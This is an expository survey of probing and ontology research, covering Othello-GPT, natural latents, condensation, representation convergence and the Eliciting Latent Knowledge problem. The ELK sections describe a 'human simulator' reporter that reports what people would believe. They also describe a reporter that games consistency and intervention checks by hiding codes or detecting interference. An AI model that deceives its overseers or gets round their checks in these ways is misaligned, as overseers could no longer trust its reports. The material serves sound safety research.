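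In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed evaluating probes by description length instead of accuracy. In one version, the receiver already has the activations, and the sender transmits the labels as a probe plus corrections for its mistakes. In another, the sender transmits the labels in batches, and both sides retrain the probe after each batch to help compress the next. Either way, a concept that requires a large probe or many examples to learn takes more bits to transmit, even if the final accuracy is the same.

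Neither method settled which probe to use. Sutter and colleagues (2025) say the debate was never resolved and has returned with alignment maps. More recent work has compared what a probe can read from the activations with what it could read from the input.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make this comparison part of a definition. Under their definition, a network contains a model of some part of the world if a function from a simple class, such as linear functions, can recover it from the activations. The network has learned that model only if no function from the same class can recover it directly from the input. For example, word co-occurrence counts already contain roughly linear information about gender and geography, so a network that receives those counts as input needn't have learned a model of either.

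Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the comparison into a scale. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap that the probe covers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, transformers combined the results of several studies and had to estimate how much the true effect varied between them. A probe for the studies' total precision scored 0.64 on familiar data, where the floor was 0.01 and the ceiling was 0.82. On a different kind of data it scored 0.40, with a floor of 0.09 and a ceiling of 0.47. The probe covered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling on the familiar data and 82% on the other, so the drop in score came from less informative data and not from a worse representation.

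Garg also reanalysed four well-known probing studies of language models, on geography, truth, user demographics and the board game Othello. Some of their claims held up against a baseline based on the input text, but the text largely explained others.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with interventions to study Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a grid of 64 squares, and a move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. The transformer's only input was the names of the squares played, and it learned to predict legal moves. After it trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate rose to only 0.02% when the training games left out one of the four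 possible opening moves, so the transformer hadn't just memorised the games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained transformer. Nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on the untrained transformer. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

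A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Their probe predicted whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than the disc's colour.

| Probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
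| Linear: mine, theirs or empty | 99.6% |

The labels "mine/theirs" and "black/white" contain the same information if we know whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is theirs, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it can't read the colour even when both are available, for the same reason that no weighted sum of two inputs computes XOR. If the network had stored colour linearly, "mine" would have needed the nonlinear probe.

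"Mine" and "black" can each be defined in terms of the other, like Goodman's "green" and "grue". "Mine" is "black on black's turns and white on white's", and we can define "black" from "mine" in the same way, so neither word is simpler in every language. But the network's layers can read "mine" with a weighted sum and need extra steps to read "black", which gives us a reason to use "mine" that doesn't depend on English.

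Describing discs as yours or your opponent's also makes sense for the task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on this distinction. Nanda and colleagues found some further evidence for it inside the network, where certain attention heads attended only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's.

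The interventions show that the network uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the output of their nonlinear probe indicated a changed disc, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the new board. The predictions had 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

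Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors by adding a single "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations. That is hardly different from 0.12, so we can't tell from successful editing which variables are the network's own. On any one turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from mine to theirs. The better evidence for "mine" and "theirs" is that one fixed direction works on every turn. If we described that direction in terms of colour, its meaning would have to reverse after each move.

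This supports "mine" and "theirs" as variables the network uses, but they aren't its whole ontology. Linear probes can also read which discs have just been flipped. Removing that signal for one disc often made the network predict moves as if the disc hadn't flipped. Measured against those moves, its errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49 per position. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes settled on the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable, though editing its board representation still worked in these positions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one circuit for finding legal moves, including simpler ones it can use when few squares are empty.

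### Ties that no cost breaks

For Othello-GPT, one map was simpler than the other, but some systems have two equally simple maps. Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs and outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, the gate computes AND. If high means 0 and low means 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. Each map is a single rule for reading voltages, and both correctly predict the result of every intervention. Méloux and colleagues faced the same choice with networks when they had to decide which activations of each neuron counted as 0 and which as 1.

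In 2001 the philosopher Oron Shagrir described a gate whose voltages can be low, medium or high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes AND if we group medium with low as 0, and OR if we group medium with high as 1. These two descriptions aren't just relabellings of each other, because they group the voltages differently. Both are true, and each needs one threshold.

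Shagrir argued that what such a system computes depends partly on what its states represent, and therefore on its task and surroundings. The relevant description is AND if the gate opens a vault only when two keys have turned, and only a high voltage releases the lock. It is OR if the gate sounds an alarm when either of two sensors detects smoke, and a medium voltage is enough to ring the bell.

Other philosophers have resisted the appeal to representation. Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that we may have to look at the surrounding system, but thinks the gate's function there is enough to identify the computation, without any claim about what the voltages represent. Joe Dewhurst would identify the computation by the physical differences the device responds to, and treat AND and OR as our interpretations. That removes the ambiguity, but makes it harder to say that two gates with different voltages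 compute the same thing. One can also accept that the gate computes both functions. Geiger and colleagues are sympathetic to this permissive view, and note that ruling out either reading requires appealing to something beyond our ability to control the system.

Inside a network, later layers play the role of the lock or the bell. If a neuron behaves like Shagrir's gate, we can set it to its medium value and see whether the next layer responds as it does to low or to high. This test doesn't help with the two-level gate, because we can reverse the labels in the later layers too. But we can't reverse the labels of inputs and outputs that already have meanings, such as the words a language model takes in and produces, or a and b in the XOR network, whose meanings we stipulated. With those meanings fixed, "both inputs are on" and "not both inputs are on" are two names for the same internal distinction,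 and choosing between them rarely matters. An exception is Armstrong and Mindermann's planner and reward with both signs reversed, which fixed inputs and outputs don't rule out.

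## Natural latents and agreement between ontologies

In Othello-GPT, one reason to prefer "mine" and "theirs" was that the game's rules depend on that distinction. More generally, the structure of the world may lead any capable learner to use certain concepts. If so, we could predict much of a system's ontology from what it learned about, before looking inside it.

The researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of a system's details but keeps what matters for prediction. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, break the hypothesis into separate claims, which come down to three:

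- **The world has good summaries.** We can predict most of what a gear will do from its speed and temperature, without tracking its atoms.
- **Learners find them.** Most learning systems draw on the same small set of summaries. They track a gear's speed or its temperature, but not arbitrary mixtures of the two.
- **People and neural networks are both among those learners.** Their concepts should therefore overlap.

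The first claim is hardly controversial, but it doesn't imply the other two. Chan and colleagues also distinguish all three from a mathematical proposal that natural abstractions depend only on information repeated across many parts of a system. For example, we can estimate a gear's speed from any small patch of it, but we can learn almost nothing about distant atoms from the velocity of one atom.

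### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the proposal into a theorem. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model introduces to explain observations. Suppose the observations have two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

H(Λ | X₁) is the average number of bits we still need to specify Λ once we know X₁. Mediation requires Λ to account for everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy requires each part to reveal Λ by itself. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Any sizeable region of the gas reveals the temperature, and once we know it, the details of one region tell us almost nothing about the details of a distant one. (With more than two parts, Wentworth and Lorell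 require every part to reveal Λ. A looser version only requires that we can still recover Λ after leaving out any one part.)

The central result is that if Λ satisfies mediation and another latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. In outline, the proof has three steps:

1. By redundancy, we can calculate Λ′ from either part, so Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
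2. Fix a value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But these two quantities are always equal. Independent quantities can only be equal every time if they never vary, so Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

Real latents rarely meet the conditions exactly. Let ε_med be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λ, and let ε_red be the most that either part leaves uncertain about Λ′. Then

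H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

To see why, suppose we know Λ and then learn X₁. At most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′ remain. X₁ removed at most as many bits as it shares with X₂ and Λ′ together. X₁ shares at most ε_med bits with X₂, and Λ′ adds at most ε_red more, because X₂ nearly determines Λ′.

Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between them with a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob chose. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since nothing about X₁ is left to explain once we know it, or he could use X₂. To be a function of Bob's latent in either case, Alice's must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

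### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent once we know it. For Λ′ they use the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so seeing that batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

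The theorem implies that once we know the bias, our remaining uncertainty about the first batch's majority is at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The bound falls to 0.058 bits if we track the two redundancy errors separately, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, and nearly all of it comes from coins that are close to fair.

Neither the bias nor the majority is a good natural latent by itself. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and we can calculate how much of this various latents explain.

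| Latent | Bits the batches still share | Bits one batch leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 0 |
| Majority in the first batch | 2.9 | up to 0.058 |
| Bias, sorted into ten equal ranges | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Exact bias | 0 | No finite limit |

Dividing the bias into ten ranges is a compromise between a coarse latent, which is easy to recover but explains little, and the exact bias, which explains everything but would take infinitely many flips to determine. If Alice uses the ten ranges and Bob uses the exact bias, the theorem guarantees that knowing Bob's latent leaves at most 0.63 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, out of the 3.3 bits needed to specify a range.

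The example groups 2,000 flips into only two parts. If each flip were a separate part, redundancy would fail badly, because one flip gives little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts.

### Minimality without a code

Natural latents are defined by two conditions, mediation and redundancy, which refer only to the probability distribution of the data. We don't find them by looking for the shortest description, as we do with two-part codes, where the choice of language can decide which of two close rivals is shorter. They are still simple in the sense of being minimal. By the theorem, a natural latent is a function of every latent that satisfies mediation, so each of those contains at least as much information. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each can calculate the other's, so the two latents differ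 only in how they label the values.

Every dataset has a shortest description, but many have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if both parts of the data determine the same quantity and are independent given that quantity. A fair coin X and a noisy copy Y, which is wrong 10% of the time, don't meet this requirement, because only a constant can be calculated without error from either one. If we use X as the latent, mediation holds exactly, but Y leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X. If we use no latent, X and Y still share 0.53 bits of information. A description such as "Y copies X with occasional errors" is short and useful, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that another agent will have a variable that determines X.

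### Whether networks use these latents

The theorem is about information, so "Bob's latent determines Alice's" doesn't mean that Bob has Alice's concept in a usable form. A network that just stored all of X₁ would satisfy the mediation condition. We could calculate the natural latent from what it stored, just as we could calculate "the inputs differ" from a layer that only copied a and b. In both cases, the map we used might do all the computation.

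Chan and colleagues made this objection to earlier versions of the theory. Their example is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input, yet someone who has only the output can't use that information. A claim that two systems have the same abstractions should therefore also cover how they encode them and how hard it is to translate between them. Wentworth agreed and said this was the main thing he was working on. The 2025 theorem still doesn't limit the complexity of the translation.

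Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect networks to use natural latents when they exist. A system that predicts one part of the world from another through a narrow channel would benefit from sending the smallest sufficient summary. A system that must cope with missing inputs would benefit from tracking information that several inputs repeat. Both arguments are plausible but informal, and they address only what would be useful. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that no theorem showed that training or evolution produces such latents.

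Another objection is that whether a variable is a natural latent depends on how we divide the observations into parts. Suppose two particles are either both near +10 or both near −10, with small independent errors. We can tell which side they are on from either position, so the side is a natural latent. But we can also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do. Then we can tell the side only from the centre of mass, so that information is no longer redundant and the side is not a natural latent.

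Wentworth answers that physical influences are local, which gives us a strongly preferred way to divide the world. On his view, it would make no sense to use variables that mix five distant patches of space. Chan and colleagues were not convinced, because it seems reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Locality helps with a network's inputs, since images have neighbouring pixels and texts have neighbouring words. It helps much less with activations, where we can often rotate the axes without changing what the network computes.

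Several of the early theorems also applied only at infinite distance, while most useful concepts matter over a limited range. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this objection too, and the newer theorem largely resolves it by including error terms for finite data. He also conceded that he had been too quick to call it basically proven that summaries of distant systems have few dimensions. None of the theorems explained why abstractions should form a discrete set. The mathematics defined everything the parts share as a single object, without dividing it into separate concepts such as speed and temperature.

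Finally, Chan and colleagues worried that nobody had run a major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced a plan to test the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he had run small checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than produce results that others couldn't fault. That is a sensible way to develop a theory, but it gives other people little evidence that the hypothesis is true.

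### Translating between two given ontologies

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its model of the world. If its goal refers to the movement of atoms, for example, and the new model has no atoms, the agent has to translate the goal before it can pursue it.

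In de Blanc's setting, each model has a finite number of states. For each action, a matrix T gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of what the agent will sense in each state. The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and a map ψ back, both of which can be probabilistic, such that

T_new ≈ ψ T_old φ  and  A_new ≈ A_old φ

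In the first formula, read from right to left, we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The same procedure has to work in the other direction. A computer search adjusts both translation maps to reduce the total error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map found in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The goal therefore still referred to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

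The maps were less accurate in the middle. An agent that moves right from the middle square should reach the fourth, but multiplying out de Blanc's matrices gives a translated prediction of only 36% for the fourth square and 50% for the right-hand end. The goal still translated correctly because it concerned a square that the agent's sensors could identify. A goal of standing on one of the middle squares would have been harder to translate.

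Unlike natural latents, this approach can handle models that disagree about the world. But it doesn't guarantee that the best map is unique, and the search found several local optima even in this tiny example. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

### Organising information for questions

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is also meant to show when different agents must have similar concepts. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it by imagining an information desk with a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The best way to organise the notebooks is the one that leaves the clerk the least text to fetch, regardless of how much text is stored.

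*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin selects animals or tools as the topic, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic takes one bit and each word takes one more, for four bits in total. The table shows how many bits we have to read to learn one, two or three of the words.

| How we organise the information | One word | Two words | Three words |
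|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A full notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A shared topic and a choice for each word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Theoretical minimum | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Description length doesn't distinguish between the first and third rows, because both store four bits. Condensation selects the third, where we never read anything irrelevant or read the same thing twice. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski calls this property local relevance.

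The topic is also an exact natural latent, since each word reveals it and the words are independent once we know it. But a natural latent captures only what all the parts share. Condensation also represents information that only some parts share and information found in just one, so it can describe a whole system of concepts. This partly answers the objection that the earlier theory treated all shared information as a single object.

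A condensation is perfect if every set of questions takes the minimum number of bits to answer, as in the third row. Eisenstat proved that any two approximately perfect condensations of the same questions must have latents that approximately correspond. As with natural latents, however, a perfect condensation may not exist. Suppose the three answers are a, b and a xor b, where a and b are independent fair coins. Any two answers are independent, so they share no information and each needs its own bit. That makes three bits, but the three answers together contain only two, so no set of notebooks achieves the minimum for every set of questions.

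The variables in two good condensations may not match one to one. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives the example of a random walk, which moves up or down by one step at a time. We can summarise the walk by recording its position at a time near the middle, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Another summary might use slightly different times. Each variable in one summary is then approximately determined by a few variables in the other, but the variables don't pair off. The two summaries are related ontologies, and we have no obvious reason to prefer either.

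Kirchner turned the condensation score into a test of features from language models, including GPT-2. On the openings of children's stories, sparse autoencoder features scored better than principal components, and both scored better than random directions. Principal components scored better on another task, in which GPT-2 had to recognise a repeat of the first word, which came from a list of 50. The autoencoder used separate features for individual words, each active on about 2% of inputs, while each principal component divided the whole list into two groups. The better-scoring method therefore depends on whether the information consists of rare yes-or-no facts or a choice among many options.

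A good score also doesn't show how a model uses a concept. Kirchner trained a small transformer on the three-word data, and a simple probe could read the topic from its activations perfectly. The transformer can use the topic to predict the second and third words, but not the first, because it has no information about the topic before it receives a word. If we tag the topic with the words it helps the model predict, we leave out the first word. But the first word also contains the topic, so with this tag, answering a question about the first two words takes four bits instead of three. The condensation score therefore favors tags that fit the data over tags that fit the model's predictions.

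Kirchner didn't test Eisenstat's agreement theorem, but suggests training two autoencoders from different random seeds and checking whether they find the same concepts when both score well. This would be worth doing because many sparse features change with the seed. Demski notes another limitation of condensation, which is that, like natural latents, it ignores how much computation is needed. The clerk can take as long as necessary to work out an answer from the notebooks.

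### Do different models converge?

If learners tend to find the same abstractions, networks with different designs and training data should develop similar representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They compared vision models with language models using captioned images. For each image, they found the other images that a vision model represented most similarly, then checked whether a language model also represented the captions of those images as most similar to the first image's caption. The overlap was larger for more capable models.

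*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence across different kinds of models, and even the human brain, "already overwhelming", but says researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to. Other work from 2026 disputes how much of the similarity is real.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can look more alike by chance. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. With a limited number of inputs, unrelated representations get higher CKA scores when they have more dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Comparing two 30-layer models this way gives 900 chances of a high score, compared with 100 for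 two 10-layer models.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and captions many times and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. The trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Neighbour overlap is less vulnerable to chance because its expected value for unrelated models is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, the expected overlap is 1%, regardless of the models' width.

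Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can hide a global trend. When they applied it to the best match over all layers for the LLaMA-1 models, the trend with model size went from 0.68 to −0.85. But when they compared fixed layers, at the middle or end of the language models, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

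Shi and colleagues also looked at two other disputed results. Neighbour overlap had collapsed in larger sets of test inputs, which seemed to show that models share only coarse structure. They attribute at least part of the collapse to using a fixed number of neighbours, because the ten nearest items in a larger set are closer together and harder to rank. The overlap was nearly stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues, 2026) had found global agreement in minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items using the shortest possible total length of links. But about 88% of the links that the trees shared connected an item to its nearest neighbour, so this agreement mostly repeats the local result.

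Shared architecture can also make models look alike. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Similarity between the trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input and strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. A high CKA therefore needn't come from learning, but training may still produce shared concepts, since trained models could agree less overall while agreeing more about what matters for their tasks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends studying what representations do within the whole system, because some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation.

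Whether two models have converged also depends on which differences between their representations we ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't assess the Platonic claim until someone specifies those differences. Suppose we count two representations as the same whenever a linear map turns one into the other, and we compare them on 1,000 inputs. If the first model has 4,000 dimensions, its 1,000 activations can be linearly independent, and when they are, some linear map will turn them into any other set of 1,000 activations. The models would then count as converging whatever they had learned. If we instead require every distance between activations to match, models with different widths and training objectives will generally not count as converging.

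The evidence for shared neighbourhoods is the strongest, and it suggests that different models pick up some of the same structure in the world. But even if the models agreed on every distance, we wouldn't know which variables they use. When we rotated the hidden activations of the earlier two-module network by 45 degrees, the distances between them stayed the same, but the modules were no longer visible in its wiring.

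## Simplicity penalties in eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a network has many of the same concepts as people, questioning it still requires a map from its concepts to theirs. One way to get a map is to train a second network to answer questions about what the first one represents. But several maps can give the same answers in training, and a simplicity penalty may then determine whether the answers come from the first network's concepts or people's.

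In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem of getting a network to reveal knowledge that it has but doesn't report. They proposed a series of penalties and looked for a case in which each one would fail.

### Two reporters with the same training answers

In their example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery that people can't follow in detail. A network called the predictor receives the start of a camera recording and a plan of action, and predicts the rest of the recording. The AI then picks a plan whose predicted recording looks good to people.

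The recording might look good because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the recording in the second case, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people are sure what happened.

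For simplicity, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that the predictor and the people each reason with a causal graph with probabilities attached. The predictor's graph might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a variable for where the diamond is. The paper calls the problem of matching two such models ontology identification. A direct translator would find the points that contain the diamond and check whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator would look only at the plan and the recording and work out what a person who saw them would believe.

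| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a picture | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The two reporters disagree only in the last row, where no observer could supply the correct label. A wrong label would be worse than none, because the simulator would reproduce the mistake and the translator would be penalized for answering correctly.

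Better data helps up to a point. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and a human operator secretly exploits flaw 9. An observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, but the operator can label the case correctly, which rules out a reporter that copies the observer. A reporter that checks all 100 flaws would still pass, yet it would miss an attack based on physics that people don't understand. Christiano and colleagues concluded that they would also need to penalize bad reporters for how they work.

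### When the translation outgrows the human model

The obvious penalty is on complexity, because a translator seems shorter than a simulator. The simulator has to contain the whole human model, including how every concept affects the others, while the translator only has to define each concept in the predictor's terms.

But the length of the simulator depends only on the human model, while the length of the translator also depends on how far apart the two ontologies are. Suppose the human model has 10,000 concepts and takes 1,000,000 bits to describe. Suppose also that each definition in the translator takes 20 bits for every level of detail (such as solid objects, molecules and atoms) between the two models.

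| Levels between the models | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 5 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 8 | 1,600,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

The penalty selects the translator below five levels and the simulator above five. We could instead train a separate reporter for each question. If a question involves only 10 concepts, its translator takes 200 bits per level, while the simulator may still need the whole human model. There is then still a crossover, but at 5,000 levels.

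Christiano and colleagues admit that the physical world doesn't have unlimited levels of detail. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which the network's concepts are neither coarser nor finer than ours and we would hardly recognise them as concepts. They wanted a method that works however the predictor thinks, so one plausible failure was enough for them to reject a complexity penalty, though their argument doesn't show that such a penalty usually fails.

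They also give a more precise example in the Game of Life. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only the number of living cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People recognise objects by their behavior, such as moving diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human model only describes what the object does, which needn't take many more bits for an object with more cells. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is shorter than the translator.

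### Why computation time offers more hope

To answer even one question, the simulator has to work out which events would best explain the whole recording, while the translator can look the answer up in the predictor. A penalty on computation time might therefore favor the translator where a penalty on length fails to. However, a larger predictor also takes longer to read. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even a simple question could involve a great many of them.

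It is often easy to calculate the effects of known causes and very hard to reason back from effects to causes. Encrypting a message takes a moment, for instance, but recovering it without the key can be practically impossible. The predictor has already done much of this backward reasoning, and the translator can reuse the results, while the simulator has to do its own reasoning in human terms. Larger predictors take longer to read, but they have also solved harder problems, so the translator's advantage could grow along with the time it needs.

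Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the translator needs 10¹² steps to read the predictor. If the simulator can explain every training recording in 10¹⁰ steps, the time penalty selects the simulator. If some recordings would take the simulator 10¹⁴ steps, the penalty can select the translator. So for the penalty to select the translator, the training data must include cases that are hard for the simulator, that the predictor has already solved, and that people can label correctly. An encrypted message that the predictor can't read doesn't help, because both reporters fail on it.

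Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a suitable dataset exists, so they considered this counterexample much weaker than the one against penalizing complexity. They would also have accepted a reporter that was not fully honest. If translation were even a useful shortcut inside the fastest reporter, training would have produced it, and there might be a way to extract it.

### Looking early, and working with only one predictor

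We could also penalize the reporter for all the computation used to produce the activations it reads, as well as for its own. A predictor that simulates events in order will represent the theft before it finishes the recording. The translator can answer as soon as the diamond leaves the vault, while the simulator has to wait in case a later clue, such as a tear in the fake picture, reveals the theft.

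The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera shows a fixed picture, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping once it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. In this case it stops early and gives the wrong answer.

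A translator is like a dictionary for one particular language, which suggests a different approach. If we changed how the predictor represents diamonds, the translator would produce nonsense, but a simulator would keep working as long as it could still find the recording. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. This has some justification, because a dictionary between two languages contains a lot of information about both. If we already know the human model, the bits in the translator can also help to describe the predictor.

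A simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of one predictor and giving nonsense answers for any other. The description may not add many bits, since a predictor can have an enormous number of variables that all follow a few simple laws, as the cells in the Game of Life do. In the invented example with eight levels, a predictor that takes 50,000 bits to describe would raise the simulator's length to 1,050,000 bits, still well below the translator's 1,600,000.

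### Checking answers against one another

The last penalty compares answers to different inputs. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of hiding the theft by tampering with the camera. Some plans include a step that repeatedly accesses one part of the computer's memory, which raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor's calculations include this effect, but people think the step makes no difference.

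With that step, the diamond will look safe about half the time. A person who sees it looking safe will think either the vault worked or someone tampered with the camera, and find the two equally likely. Averaged over all the recordings, the simulator gives about a 25% chance of each and almost no chance of both. If the two events were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The translator gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of stopping the thief, with no such connection between them. The strange connection in the simulator's answers comes from the way people reason back from a recording, so we could penalize it.

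A bad reporter could learn to remove these connections, but it would need to predict which of its answers we were going to compare. Because it gives each answer without access to the others, honest reporting might be the simplest way to keep them consistent.

The counterexample relies on a model of intermediate size. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹²N, a model of size 2N might be enough to find the mistakes that matter for the checks. The reporter could consult it many times and still do less work than a translator. This is the most speculative of the counterexamples, and Christiano and colleagues call the argument "very far from watertight".

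"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" advises anyone who has to use these methods immediately to train many reporters with different penalties and data, and to distrust a plan if any of them reports tampering. This would avoid having to choose one simplicity criterion, but it would still depend on at least one reporter revealing the tampering.

### Nearly two hundred further attempts

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* report 197 entries, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by surviving all the counterexamples already published, even if the judges had found a new one.

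One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. If two recordings look identical but a theft occurred in only one, the simulator gives the same answer to both, while the translator gives different ones. But a simulator can treat the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the recording would think there was a 10% chance of theft. The simulator can use the seed to answer "stolen" in a tenth of such cases, whether or not those are the real thefts, so its answers vary without telling us anything more.

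Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help another AI with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's state. A reporter can earn this reward by hiding a code in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

Sam Marks suggested requiring answers to change smoothly. For example, a thief might raise a screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the recording. The tenth attempt differs very little from the ninth, so the translator gives nearly the same answers, but the simulator switches from "gone" to "there". This works only if similar events have similar activations. They may not if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, because inserting the word "not" would greatly change the meaning while barely changing the predictor's state.

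Abram Demski proposed testing the reporter with interventions. We would change the predictor's state until the reporter changed one answer, run the rest of the predictor, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now made sense. A reporter can defeat this test by checking one part of the state for signs of interference and treating any change there as an instruction to simulate a different situation. It then describes what a person would expect in that situation. Like an unrestricted alignment map, it passes the test by doing the computation itself.

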